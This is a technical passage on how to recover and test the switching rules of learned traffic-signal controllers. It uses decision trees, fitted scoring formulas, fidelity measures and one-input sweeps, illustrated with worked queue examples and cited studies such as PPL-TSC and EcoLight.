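A tree that splits on one queue at a time can produce only vertical and horizontal boundaries on the chart of served against waiting queues. It therefore suits a served-lane or waiting-lane rule but not a ratio rule, whose boundary slopes.

Suppose a controller switches when served/waiting is below 0.5. There are 420 states with 0 to 20 served cars and 1 to 20 waiting cars, and the controller switches in 110 of them. A tree needs 19 splits to reproduce this rule exactly from the two raw queues, starting with served ≤ 0.5, waiting ≤ 2.5, served ≤ 1.5 and waiting ≤ 4.5. The splits form a staircase along the line served/waiting = 0.5, and none of the 19 cutoffs is a threshold that the controller uses.

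A smaller tree is easier to believe and more misleading. With two levels, CART produces the rule "switch if at most 6 cars are being served and at least 9 are waiting". This matches 382 of the 420 states, or 91%. Its mistakes lie along the slope:

| Served | Waiting | Ratio | Controller | Two-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | switch | keep |
| 3 | 8 | 0.38 | switch | keep |
| 6 | 9 | 0.67 | keep | switch |
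| 8 | 18 | 0.44 | switch | keep |

With the ratio served/waiting as a third input, CART needs only one split, at 0.487, to match the controller's action in every state. The cutoff is slightly below 0.5 because CART places it midway between 9/19, the largest ratio at which the controller switches, and 0.5, the smallest at which it keeps the current phase. States with an empty waiting lane need separate treatment because the ratio is undefined there. If the software fills in zero, the tree will group these states with those in which the controller switches.

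Abohariri, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Inferring Traffic Control Policies with Supervised Learning* that this problem is serious in practice. They wanted to know whether outsiders, such as bus operators, could work out a signal's hidden rule from its decisions. To test this, they trained several kinds of model to imitate a controller whose rule they knew, MaxPressure, which compares sums of vehicle counts across many lanes. The training data were simulated decisions at a single junction and at the centre of a five-junction network, in moderate traffic with an arrival probability of 0.10 to 0.20 per second.

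| Test traffic | Logistic regression | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single junction, same demand as training | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Network, same demand as training | 99% | 99% | 52% |
| Single junction, lighter (0.05) | 74% | 75% | 30% |
| Network, heavier (0.30) | 98% | 94% | 39% |

Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the counts for each phase and picks the phase with the largest sum. MaxPressure works the same way, so the 99% reflects a model whose form fits the rule. The tree had the same counts but had to approximate the sums with steps across many lanes at once. The poor results at unfamiliar demand fit this explanation, because a tree's output stays constant beyond the range of its training data, while a weighted sum keeps changing with the counts.

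Even 99% accuracy would not establish which rule the controller follows. Abohariri and colleagues also gave the models extra inputs, such as speeds and detector occupancy, and ranked the inputs by importance. At the single junction, logistic regression and the neural network reached 96% and 97% accuracy across all demand levels. MaxPressure uses vehicle counts on both incoming and exit lanes, but the seven highest-ranked inputs in the regression were all exit-lane counts. In the network, the top eleven were all incoming-lane counts, and the exit lanes scored close to zero.

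The two rankings measure importance differently. Exits at an isolated junction also probably seldom fill, so a model can predict well without accounting for them. Its accuracy on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show what the signal would do if an exit were blocked.

A tree's inputs should therefore include the ratio of the queues, or the difference between them, whenever a sloping rule is plausible. However, the two queues and their ratio or difference change together in ordinary traffic, so CART may split on the ratio even when the controller uses only the served queue. Including states with unusual combinations of queues, such as those from the hand-placed starts described earlier, makes this error less likely.

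### Smaller trees and rules in words

The two-level tree in the ratio example has one more split, at 8.5 served cars, with "keep" on both sides. CART adds it because one group is slightly purer than the other. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) removes such splits automatically, without changing the tree's actions.

They then prune further, starting with the branches the tree uses least. After each cut, they run the tree again and accept the cut only if the reward does not fall below a minimum. This minimum limits both the loss in one step and the total loss. If the original reward is 100, the permitted loss per step is 5 and the overall floor is 80, a tree that now scores 92 must score at least 87 after the next cut. When a batch of cuts fails, the program halves the batch and tries again until it has isolated the branches that matter.

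Ringer and Tokic tested this on standard control tasks, not traffic. On a simulated lunar landing, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the original network's reward, one with 126 leaves earned 62%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. The rewards varied so much between episodes that the higher reward at 32 leaves than at 126 may be due to chance. The same noise affects decisions to accept or reject a cut.

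Pruning by reward can also produce a tree with the wrong threshold. In the worked example with longer lost time, any threshold from two to four cars gave a delay within 10% of the best. A pruned tree that switched at four cars could therefore pass the reward test even if the controller switched at two. The tree's agreement with the controller near the suspected threshold needs a separate check.

Fitting a tree only to states near a boundary also keeps it compact. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) does this by extending an earlier method called SILVER. The new version computes SHAP attributions for many states, groups them into one cluster per action, and finds points midway between clusters. It converts each point back into a state, runs the original policy on that state to get an action, and fits a tree or regression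 to the resulting state-action pairs. The earlier version inferred the action from the clusters, which becomes unreliable with more than two actions.

This focuses on states near the decision boundary, to which VIPER gives little weight. But in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, it produced only 36 boundary points, very few for a tree with 16 inputs. Those inputs were also numbers produced by a neural network, so a split such as "feature 12 ≤ 14173.283" has no obvious meaning. Using queue lengths as inputs would avoid that problem. With a keep/switch controller, an analyst can also find the boundary more simply, by selecting the states in which the two Q values are nearly equal.

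Many readers would prefer a sentence to a tree. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fit a small tree to each input separately and use its cutoffs to define levels such as "low" and "high". They then group similar states and fill in a template. For a traffic signal, the result might be "served queue is low AND waiting queue is high". They turn the sentences back into rules a computer can run, and score them on length, duplicated conditions, coverage of recorded states, agreement with the policy and performance in the task. In tests on three public environments and a telecoms problem, the rules performed satisfactorily on some tasks.

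The scores are useful because a vague sentence can sound right. For the ratio rule and its 420 states, separate trees would put the boundary between "low" and "high" at 6.5 cars in the served queue and 10.5 in the waiting queue. The controller switches in 30 of the 70 states where both queues are "low" and keeps in the other 40. The condition "both queues are low" would therefore appear in the explanations of both actions, and the count of duplicates would detect the repetition.

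### Checking whether a split is stable

CART chooses one split at a time, so a small change in the data can change the first split and, with it, all the splits below. In the ratio example without the ratio input, CART chose a first cutoff of 6.5 served cars, which gives an average Gini index of 0.195. A cutoff of 5.5 gives 0.196, so CART could choose it instead if the log were slightly different.

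To test for this, an analyst can draw whole runs at random from the log, with replacement, until the new log has as many runs as the old one, and then fit a new tree. After repeating this a few hundred times, the analyst can check how often each input supplies the first split and how widely its cutoff varies. If "waiting ≤ 9.5" comes first in almost every tree, the log has enough data to locate that split well. If the first split alternates between the waiting queue and the served queue, the two are probably interchangeable as predictors. Trees that look different can still choose the same actions, so it also helps to compare their actions on a fixed set of states.

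Resampling only tests whether the log was large and varied enough. Testing whether another controller would learn the same rule requires retraining from new random seeds and extracting a tree from each result. If the cutoff is steady within each controller's log but differs between controllers, each value may be a real threshold for that controller.

A false threshold can pass both of these tests if the traffic is always the same, so changing the traffic is a good way to catch it. If the waiting queue in the ratio example never exceeds 10 cars, the first cutoff on the served queue falls from 6.5 to 3.5, although the controller is unchanged. The cutoff on the ratio barely moves, from 0.487 to 0.472.

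## Fitting a scoring formula and measuring agreement

A decision tree copies a rule with a sloping boundary badly because it tests one input at a time. A scoring formula like MaxPressure's avoids this problem by scoring each phase and giving green to the one with the highest score. A short formula can also act as a surrogate for a neural network, but the formula's thresholds are harder to spot than a tree's cutoffs, and it can match the network's choices closely without capturing the network's rule.

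### How a bonus becomes a threshold

Many scoring formulas add a fixed bonus *c* to the phase that is already green. The signal then changes only when:

score of another phase > score of the current phase + c

The bonus is therefore a threshold that another phase's lead must exceed. In the simplest case, each score is the number of vehicles on the phase's lanes. If the bonus c is 3, the signal changes when another phase has four vehicles and the served lanes are empty, nine when the served lanes hold five, and 14 when they hold ten.

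On the switching-curve chart, this boundary is a sloping line that starts at 3 on the vertical axis. It is not a served-lane, waiting-lane or ratio rule, but someone who recorded only changes made with an empty served lane would report a waiting-lane threshold of four cars. The logistic fit to both queues can distinguish this rule from a waiting-lane threshold because it gives the two queues equal and opposite weights. Dividing its intercept by the served-lane weight gives the bonus.

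A formula can also discourage changes by multiplying the score of every phase except the current one by a discount, such as 0.7. The signal then changes when 0.7 × waiting > served, which is a ratio rule that changes the phase when served/waiting falls below β = 0.7. A fixed bonus of 3 and a discount of 0.7 can both represent reluctance to lose time, but they disagree in some states. The signal changes only under the discount when two cars are served and three are waiting, and only under the bonus when 20 are served and 24 are waiting.

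### Writing, checking and fitting the formula

Xie and colleagues developed PPL-TSC, a method that searches for a scoring formula to imitate a trained controller. They call the controller the teacher and the formula the student. The student gives phase *p* the score

U(p) = f(traffic for phase p) + β(p)

and chooses the phase with the highest score. The function *f* is the same for every phase and every junction. The bias β(p) is a constant for one phase at one junction (unrelated to the β in the ratio rule).

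A language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash in the main experiments) writes candidates for *f* as short Python functions. It receives a description of the teacher's inputs and, after the first round, also sees earlier formulas with their results. The default search keeps five formulas and runs for up to five generations. One search costs about 3.5 US cents in language-model fees.

A program then tests each candidate formula. The code must run and return a finite number, even for extreme inputs. It must also pass three traffic checks: more demand for a phase must not lower its score, removing all demand must not raise it, and already being green must not lower it. The language model gets a description of any failure and repairs the formula.

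Next, a numerical search finds the biases that make the student agree with as many of the teacher's recorded decisions as possible. Finally, the student runs the signals in the simulator and receives the joint score:

J = F + exp(min(Δ, 0))

Here F is fidelity and Δ is the relative improvement in average travel time over the teacher. If the student's travel time is 10% longer than the teacher's, the second term is about 0.90, which lowers the joint score about as much as losing ten percentage points of fidelity. If its travel time is shorter, the term stays at 1. A new formula replaces its parent only if its joint score is higher.

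The traffic checks make sense for a controller meant for use, but they limit what the method can reveal about the teacher. If a badly trained network switched back and forth between actions as the queue grew, a formula that copied it would fail the demand check, and the search would replace that formula with a tidier one.

The check on the current phase also affects the search for retention bonuses. It allows a bonus of zero but not a negative one, and the language model's prompt includes this requirement. All five example formulas that Xie and colleagues print for choosing among all phases contain a bonus for the current phase. This fits the lost-time explanation, but the prompt may have encouraged the pattern. A simple test is to remove the bonus, refit the biases and measure how far fidelity falls, especially at switches.

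### The formula recovered from MPLight

The most detailed example has MPLight as its teacher. MPLight is a neural-network controller that receives the current phase and the pressure on each movement. It estimates a value for each phase and picks the highest. The junction is Hangzhou3, a simulated four-phase junction based on one in Hangzhou, China. The recovered formula is:

f(p) = total pressure + highest pressure + 0.15 if phase p is green now

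The pressures are normalised. The first term adds up the pressure on all the directions the phase serves, much as MaxPressure does. The second term counts the busiest direction again, so a phase with one long queue can outrank one with the same total spread over two directions. The last term is the retention bonus.

The four phase biases are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34, for phases 0 to 3. They make the bonus only part of the threshold. Suppose phase 0 is green. Phase 3 takes over when its pressure terms, minus 0.34, exceed those of phase 0 plus 0.42 plus 0.15. Its pressure terms must therefore lead by 0.76 for the biases and 0.15 for the bonus, or 0.91 in all. The same calculation gives a required lead for every change:

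| Green now | Phase 0 takes over at | Phase 1 takes over at | Phase 2 takes over at | Phase 3 takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | – | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Phase 1 | 0.15 | – | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Phase 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | – | 0.73 |
| Phase 3 | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.43 | – |

A negative number means that a phase can take over even when its pressure is lower. Phase 3 needs a large pressure lead to get green and loses green easily. Averaging the pressure differences at all phase changes would therefore give a number that applies to none of them.

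To express these leads in vehicles, an analyst needs the scaling factor for pressure. If it were 20 vehicles and phase 3 had pressure in only one direction, each extra car would add 0.05 to both pressure terms, so a lead of 0.91 would take about nine cars. A student of FRAP, the controller on which MPLight builds, has a simpler scale: it divides the number of vehicles by 17 and adds 0.2 to the current phase's score. If the biases are equal, another phase needs a lead of more than 3.4 vehicles, or at least four whole vehicles.

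In other recovered formulas, the lead that a phase needs to take the green varies. The student of CoLight, a controller that also uses information from neighbouring junctions, scores a phase by its total demand V and adds 0.2V² if the phase is green. If V counts vehicles, a green phase with five vehicles stays green until another phase has more than ten, and one with ten vehicles stays green until another has more than 30.

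On Hangzhou3, the formula agreed with MPLight on 93% of decisions, while ordinary MaxPressure, a standard rule that needs no fitting, agreed on 81%. The average travel time was 84.04 seconds with the formula, 86.01 with MPLight and 103.98 with MaxPressure. The formula differs from MaxPressure in its extra pressure term, its bonus and its biases, so the higher agreement can't be credited to the bonus alone.

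The exact values of the biases are also uncertain. The search counts agreements, so if moving a bias from −0.34 to −0.30 changes no recorded decision, both values fit equally well. An analyst should report the whole range of values that give nearly the same fidelity. Xie and colleagues also calculated fidelity on the decisions they had used to fit the biases, which may have made it too high. With only four biases, any overestimate is probably small, but a new set of runs would be a fairer test.

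Across 175 searches, fitting the biases raised average fidelity from 0.55 to 0.64 but reduced the improvement in travel time from 9.8% to 7.6%. The biases therefore seem to capture the teacher's local habits, including some that don't help traffic.

### Why high agreement can mean little

A keep/switch controller keeps the current phase at most decisions. If it decides every 5 seconds and its greens last 20 seconds, each green contains three decisions to keep and one to switch. A surrogate that always predicts "keep" therefore agrees with the controller 75% of the time but misses every switch. With 60-second greens, its agreement rises to 92%.

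The 75% can also hide very different errors. In the table, each surrogate is scored on a log of the original controller's decisions, with 20-second greens:

| Surrogate | All decisions | Keeps | Switches | Typical timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 75% | 100% | 0% | unlimited |
| Switches one decision late | 75% | 100% | 0% | 5 seconds late |
| Switches one decision early | 75% | 67% | 100% | 5 seconds early |

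The surrogate that always switches 5 seconds late may have almost the right threshold. On the log, it looks the same as the one that never switches, because the recorded green ends before it would switch.

Results from PPL-TSC show that fidelity can be a weak predictor of performance. Xie and colleagues tested each kind of teacher on seven road networks with five versions of the traffic, and fitted a separate formula in each case. For EcoLight, a keep/switch controller, they fitted one student with the same two choices and another that could choose any phase. TinyLight is a small network designed for cheap hardware.

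| Teacher | Average fidelity | Student's travel time compared with teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 0.71 | 11.5% shorter |
| FRAP | 0.63 | 11.8% shorter |
| MPLight | 0.73 | 0.5% shorter |
| EcoLight, keep/switch student | 0.84 | 18.1% longer |
| EcoLight, student chooses any phase | 0.48 | 22.7% shorter |
| TinyLight | 0.64 | 8.4% longer |

On average, the student with the highest fidelity had the worst travel time and the one with the lowest fidelity had the best, but results varied widely between networks. At Hangzhou1, a single junction, EcoLight's keep/switch student had a fidelity of 0.81 and a travel time 11% shorter than the teacher's. In the 12-junction Jinan network, its fidelity was slightly higher, at 0.84, but its travel time was twice as long.

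Xie and colleagues attribute part of the problem to accumulating errors. One wrong switch changes the current phase and therefore the choices available at the next decision. A keep/switch controller at a four-phase junction can't immediately undo the mistake, because it must go through the other phases first. Each phase change loses time, and the delayed traffic then reaches neighbouring junctions at different times. If errors were independent, a surrogate with 84% fidelity would make 16 decisions in a row without a mistake only about 6% of the time.

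Missing information was probably a larger cause. The teacher, the EcoLight network, receives the demand on the green side and the total demand on the red side. The student scored the current phase and the next phase, each from its own demand. If the next phase had two cars waiting and later phases had 15, the teacher received a red-side total of 17, while the student's score for switching reflected only two. After Xie and colleagues gave the student both totals, average fidelity rose to 0.94, and travel time went from 18.1% longer than the teacher's to 2.7% shorter.

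Low fidelity can also come from a search that ends too soon. For TinyLight, which has more inputs, doubling both the number of formulas and the number of generations raised fidelity from 0.64 to 0.71. Travel time went from 8.4% longer to 1.5% shorter. An analyst should therefore check the network's inputs and extend the search before concluding that the network is too complicated for a short formula.

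Searching for fidelity alone doesn't solve the problem. Over the 175 searches, Xie and colleagues compared three goals:

| Goal of the search | Average fidelity | Student's travel time compared with teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only | 0.68 | 14.1% longer |
| Fidelity and travel time | 0.64 | 7.6% shorter |
| Travel time only | 0.55 | 12.8% shorter |

The first goal gave fidelity four percentage points higher than the second, but much longer journeys. Every mistake on a recorded decision counts equally, whether it would delay one car by a few seconds or block a junction. The recording also contains only states that the teacher reached, a weakness that DAgger addresses for decision trees.

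A shorter travel time is not evidence of a good explanation either. In the Manhattan network, CoLight's average travel time was 1,669 seconds, while its student's was 608. The student is the better controller, so it can't be an accurate account of how CoLight runs those signals. The joint score doesn't penalise this kind of difference.

### A keep/switch formula that resembles a ratio rule

With both demand totals as inputs, the search found a readable formula for EcoLight at Hangzhou2, another single junction. It matched 99% of the teacher's decisions. With *g* for green-side demand and *r* for red-side demand, the scores are:

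keep = g/√(g + 1)

switch = r·ln(1 + r)/(g + 1)

The signal changes when the second score is higher. If g and r count vehicles and the phase biases cancel out, the smallest red-side queue that causes a change is:

| Vehicles on the green side | Vehicles needed on the red side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 28 |

The boundary is close to a ratio rule, although neither score compares the ratio of the queues with a constant. If the counts are treated as continuous, the signal changes when g/r falls below a threshold that stays between about 0.73 and 0.81 for 2 to 20 vehicles on the green side. An observer of such a controller could reasonably report a learned ratio of about three-quarters. The formula would give a different boundary if the demands were shares of lane capacity, so anyone quoting that ratio needs to check the units first.

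*EcoLight*, by Chauhan, Bansal and Sen, gives independent evidence about ratios by comparing a controller trained with the two traffic densities as separate inputs with one trained with only the green side's share of the total. At a junction in Delhi, the two controllers let through similar numbers of vehicles, 1,282 and 1,260. On a 48-junction network with traffic from New York, the controller with separate inputs cleared 2,574 vehicles and the one with only the share cleared 1,148. A ratio may therefore be enough at an isolated junction but leave out something important in a network. One likely omission is the difference between two nearly empty roads and two nearly full ones.

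Chauhan and colleagues also plotted how often the share-only controllers changed phase. As the green side's share of traffic rose, changes became less common, in almost a straight line. The controllers could still have sharp thresholds, because the plot averages 16 junctions over 50 rounds of training. If each controller had its threshold at a different share, the average could fall smoothly.

They then wrote simpler controllers by hand for cheap roadside computers. These keep a phase green while its share of traffic is at least 0.17, which corresponds to a served-to-waiting ratio of about 0.2. Below that share, they change phase either at random or according to how long the current one has run. The researchers chose 0.17 by experiment rather than recovering it from the network.

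### Scoring a surrogate at its switches

It is better to report agreement separately for decisions to keep the current phase and decisions to switch. A surrogate that always keeps the phase then scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, an average of 50%, which shows that it is a poor copy. When the controller can choose among several phases, the analyst should also count how often the surrogate picks the same phase as the controller at a switch.

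To measure timing, the analyst can restart the simulator at the beginning of each recorded green and let the surrogate run the signal until it changes. The same vehicles should arrive at the same times as in the original run. The error, in seconds, is the length of the surrogate's green minus the length of the original. This distinguishes a surrogate that switches 5 seconds late from one that never switches. Each run needs a maximum waiting time, such as two minutes, and the analyst should report how often the surrogate reached it.

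The surrogate should then run the signal for whole episodes, with traffic that was not used in the fitting. If the aim is to explain the controller, travel time should be neither much longer nor much shorter than under the original. Green lengths, each phase's share of the time and the queues when the signal changes should also match, because two controllers can have the same average travel time and still treat a side road very differently.

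These tests can miss an incorrect threshold if few recorded states lie near it. A more demanding test measures agreement on states where the original controller's two action values are nearly equal. A PPO controller samples its actions, so even a perfect formula can't predict every action near the boundary. If the controller switches in 60% of such cases, a formula that always predicts a switch matches only about 60% of them. The analyst should therefore compare the formula with the controller's action probabilities.

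### Formulas trained without a teacher

Some researchers avoid the problem of imitation by training a readable formula to run the signal directly. The formula can contain thresholds, but they belong to the new controller, not the original one.

*π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues) searches for short programs that score each pair of incoming and outgoing lanes. The search repeatedly adds instructions or conditions to a program and concentrates on the versions with the shortest travel times. The best program for one Hangzhou junction adds the number of waiting vehicles to the number within 150 metres of the junction. If the outgoing lane holds more than 12 vehicles, the program subtracts that lane's whole count from the score.

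The 12 is a learned threshold that can be read directly from the program. When the outgoing lane goes from 12 vehicles to 13, the score drops by 13. However, the search runs only four to ten trials to tune a program's numerical settings, so values near 12 might work just as well. The program has no input for the current phase, so it cannot contain a retention bonus. If its signal holds a phase, the cause must be the traffic or the fixed interval between decisions.

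Gu and colleagues found that their programs had the shortest average travel time on five of six road networks, ahead of several neural controllers. They argue that imitation may prevent a program from becoming better than its teacher. The PPL-TSC students can outperform their teacher when the search also rewards short travel times, but they do so partly by departing from the teacher's behavior.

*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) searches for a single mathematical expression instead of a program. One formula for Hangzhou multiplies a lane's occupancy by the square of the number of vehicles near the junction. If all vehicles are near the junction and the lanes have equal capacity, ten vehicles in one lane get a score proportional to 10³, or 1,000. On the same scale, two lanes with seven vehicles each together score 2 × 7³, or 686. The one long queue therefore scores higher than the two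 medium ones, even though the two hold more vehicles in total.

The meaning of a rule such as "half full" depends on how occupancy is defined. In the same formula, occupancy is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. If each lane has room for 20 cars and ten are waiting on the incoming lane, that lane is half full but the input is 0.25. Like π-Light, SymLight has no current-phase input. It chooses a phase every 20 seconds, so this setting partly determines how long it holds a phase.

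*Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) comes closer to explaining a network. Its formula scores each phase by adding up weighted measures of traffic, each raised to a power, and multiplying the sum by a factor that depends on how much yellow or all-red time switching to that phase would require. This factor can create a ratio threshold, as in the 0.7 example. Increasing any one traffic measure must always move a phase's score in the same direction, so an engineer can predict the effect.

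Ault and colleagues trained the formula alongside a deep Q-network. The formula ran the signal, the network learned from the resulting traffic, and the formula learned to choose the same phase as the network. In simulations of a busy junction in Murray, Utah, this reduced delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated control, although a deep Q-network that ran the signal itself reduced it further. Adjusting the formula directly to reduce delay also worked well, but took hundreds of simulated days to match actuated control. A person can inspect each part of the formula, but it has 352 adjustable numbers at that junction, so the whole switching rule would be hard to work out by hand.

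Language models can also write directly trained controllers. In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask one for scoring code and a description of the strategy. The description might describe a score that rises more steeply once more than five vehicles are waiting. Only the code affects the test results, so the description could be wrong without worsening them. The code is therefore the place to look for a threshold.

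These formulas don't necessarily explain a separate neural controller, even if both produce short travel times, because different thresholds can perform almost equally well. The search methods can still help if they are used to find formulas that match the controller's decisions. Xie and colleagues adapted π-Light, SymLight and *GPLight+* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025), which evolves similar formulas, to learn from MPLight's recorded decisions.

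## Changing one input at a time to test a suspected rule

A surrogate can match every recorded decision and still contain the wrong rule, because the lengths of the two queues and how long the light has been green change together in ordinary traffic. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one input and holds the others fixed.

### Three rules that fit one log

In this example, two lanes at a junction take turns on green. Each lane receives 0.2 vehicles per second, discharges 0.5 per second on green and has room for ten. Each phase change loses 5 seconds. As before, we calculate as if traffic were a fluid.

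If the controller empties each lane and then switches, both greens have the same length *g*, and a full cycle lasts 2(g + 5) seconds. A lane must discharge as many vehicles per cycle as it receives:

0.5g = 0.2 × 2(g + 5), so g = 20 seconds

When a green ends, the waiting lane has been red for 25 seconds (5 seconds of lost time and 20 of green) and holds five vehicles, which makes it 50% full. Every switch in the log therefore happens with the served lane empty, the waiting lane 50% full and the green 20 seconds old. The rules "switch when empty", "switch at 50%" and "switch after 20 seconds" all fit the log perfectly.

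All three rules leave an average of six vehicles queueing in this traffic, so they score equally on a reward for short waits, and training would not have favored any of them either. A fourth rule, "switch when the served lane is empty and the waiting lane is at least half full", also fits, and it has the form that Hofri and Ross proved best for two queues.

### What the inputs can support

The easiest test is to read the list of inputs. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current inputs alone, so if none of them measures how long the phase has run, the policy cannot measure when 20 seconds have passed.

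The default inputs in SUMO-RL are the current phase, the density and queue of each lane, and a yes/no flag for whether the minimum green has passed. A controller could learn "switch after 20 seconds" from that flag only if the minimum green were 20 seconds. The grid controller with the reported ratio doesn't observe elapsed time, so a timer can't explain its behaviour.

Other controllers do receive elapsed time as an input. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a PPO controller that receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the elapsed green time of each active phase. Such a controller could have learned a timer rule. So could one whose network has internal memory, or one that receives the longest wait at the red light, which is close to the time since the light turned red.

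A controller can also infer elapsed time from the traffic itself. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) prove in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* that an agent needs less information to represent its history when an observation reliably indicates something about the past. In one experiment, simple learners searched a grid for a goal. A learner with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action that could not.

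While vehicles arrive at the junction at 0.2 per second, a queue of five means the light has been red for 25 seconds. A controller with no clock could therefore produce regular 20-second greens by responding to the queue, but the greens would change length if the arrival rate changed.

### Sweeping one input

The next test needs the trained network but no simulator. The analyst takes a recorded state, replaces one number, runs the network and notes the action, then repeats this over the number's whole range. The four candidate rules predict different results:

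| Input varied | Inputs held fixed | When empty | At 50% | After 20 s | Empty and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting lane, 0 to 10 | 3 served, 10 s of green | keeps throughout | switches from 5 | keeps throughout | keeps throughout |
| Waiting lane, 0 to 10 | 0 served, 10 s of green | switches throughout | switches from 5 | keeps throughout | switches from 5 |
| Served lane, 6 to 0 | 3 waiting, 10 s of green | switches at 0 | keeps throughout | keeps throughout | keeps throughout |
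| Green time, 0 to 40 s | 3 served, 3 waiting | keeps throughout | keeps throughout | switches from 20 s | keeps throughout |

The first two rows together are enough to tell all four rules apart, but neither is enough alone. With three vehicles in the served lane, a controller that requires both conditions never responds to the waiting lane. An analyst who ran only the first sweep could wrongly conclude that the controller ignores that lane. Repeating each sweep with the other inputs at several levels helps avoid this mistake.

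If the switch probability rises from 2% to 30% without the action changing, the input still matters.

A sweep should extend beyond the values that occur in normal operation. *How Force Enters Matters* (Lee, 2026) shows why, using a robot arm that had to lower a suction cup onto a case of battery cells and stop before the contact force reached 15 newtons. Lee trained two neural networks on the same demonstrations. One received the raw force readings, and the other received, through a separate route, a few numbers calculated from them. Their errors in imitating the demonstrations were indistinguishable.

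Lee then took recorded moments from the descent, replaced the force reading with one from a real contact, and scaled it up. At 8 newtons, near the top of the range in the demonstrations, the raw-force network cancelled 36% of its downward movement and the other cancelled 31%. At 12 newtons, the raw-force network cancelled 28% and the other 115% (above 100%, the arm moves back up). The two networks would have looked nearly the same in a test limited to ordinary forces.

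A simulation then showed that the raw-force network depended on the signal that the suction cup had sealed. When Lee withheld this signal, the network was still pressing down at the end of two of six episodes, but it stopped normally when the simulator gave the signal soon after contact. On the real robot, an external safety limit ended all three of this network's attempts, while the other network stopped by itself in all nine of its attempts. This small case study covered one task on one robot, but a signal controller needs the same sequence of tests.

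### Editing the input and editing the traffic

In a sweep, the analyst changes an input to the network without moving the vehicles. Alternatively, the analyst can change the traffic and let the detectors produce the new inputs. SUMO's *SaveAndLoad* explains how to load a saved simulation state without certain vehicles and then reinsert them at other positions.

Editing the input isolates one quantity, but it can create impossible states. SUMO-RL gives both the density and the queue of a lane as shares of its capacity, and stationary vehicles count towards both. In a lane with room for ten vehicles, a density of 0.2 and a queue of 0.5 would mean that the lane contains only two vehicles in total but five stationary ones. The network would still return an action, but that action would not show how the controller behaves in traffic.

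A sweep can avoid this by holding the density at 0.8 while the queue rises from 0 to 0.8, as if the same eight vehicles were stopping one by one. A second sweep can hold the queue at 0.2 while the density rises from 0.2 to 1. If the action changes only in the first sweep, the threshold depends on stationary vehicles, not on how full the lane is.

Editing the traffic avoids impossible combinations of inputs if the analyst places the vehicles sensibly, but it rarely changes only one input. Adding five vehicles at a red light raises the queue and the density, and soon the accumulated waiting time. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the system.

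Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about game-playing agents, across 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They also tested an agent on the game Amidar by altering the displayed score in several ways. The agent's results worsened by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the maps hardly changed.

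Changing an agent's environment can reveal that it relies on a proxy, even when an importance map of its inputs does not. In the video game Pong, the program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position also indicates where the ball is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work which found that trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle, although importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour made the agents play worse. Blüml and colleagues built a version in which the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This doesn't make the game harder for someone who follows the ball.

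### Changing the demand

Demand is the easiest part of the traffic to change. Suppose arrivals on one lane fall from 0.2 to 0.1 vehicles per second while the other lane still receives 0.2. The quieter lane is the waiting lane, and it is empty when its red begins.

Under "switch when empty", the busier lane needs green for 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the cycle and the quieter lane for 0.1/0.5 = 20%. The 10 lost seconds make up the other 40%, so the cycle lasts 25 seconds and the busier lane's green lasts 10. By the end of that green, the quieter lane has been red for 15 seconds and holds 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 vehicles.

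Under "switch at 50%", the quieter lane's fifth vehicle arrives after 5/0.1 = 50 seconds of red. Five of those seconds are lost time, so the busier lane's green lasts 45 seconds. Under "switch after 20 seconds", the quieter lane has been red for 25 seconds and holds 2.5 vehicles when the signal switches.

| Rule | Busier lane's green | Vehicles waiting at the switch | Average number queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
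| Switch when empty | 10 s | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Switch at 50% | 45 s | 5 | 4.5 |
| Switch after 20 s | 20 s | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The rules that performed equally well in the original traffic now perform very differently, so training on varied demand would have favored the first rule.

The first green after the change is enough to distinguish the 50% rule from the other two rules, but not to tell those two apart. Both switch at 20 seconds in that green because the busier lane still starts with six vehicles. They differ in later greens, where "switch when empty" produces greens of about 11.7 and 10.3 seconds before settling at 10.

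The interval between decisions also affects the predictions. If the controller decides every 5 seconds, it can't end a green after 11.7 seconds, so it waits until 15. Under "switch when empty", its green settles at 15 seconds with two vehicles waiting, only one decision away from the timer's 20. An analyst should calculate the predictions for the controller's actual interval before running the test. The maximum green also has to be longer than the predicted greens. A 45-second limit, like the one in the study by Treca and colleagues, would end the green at the same moment as the 50% rule.

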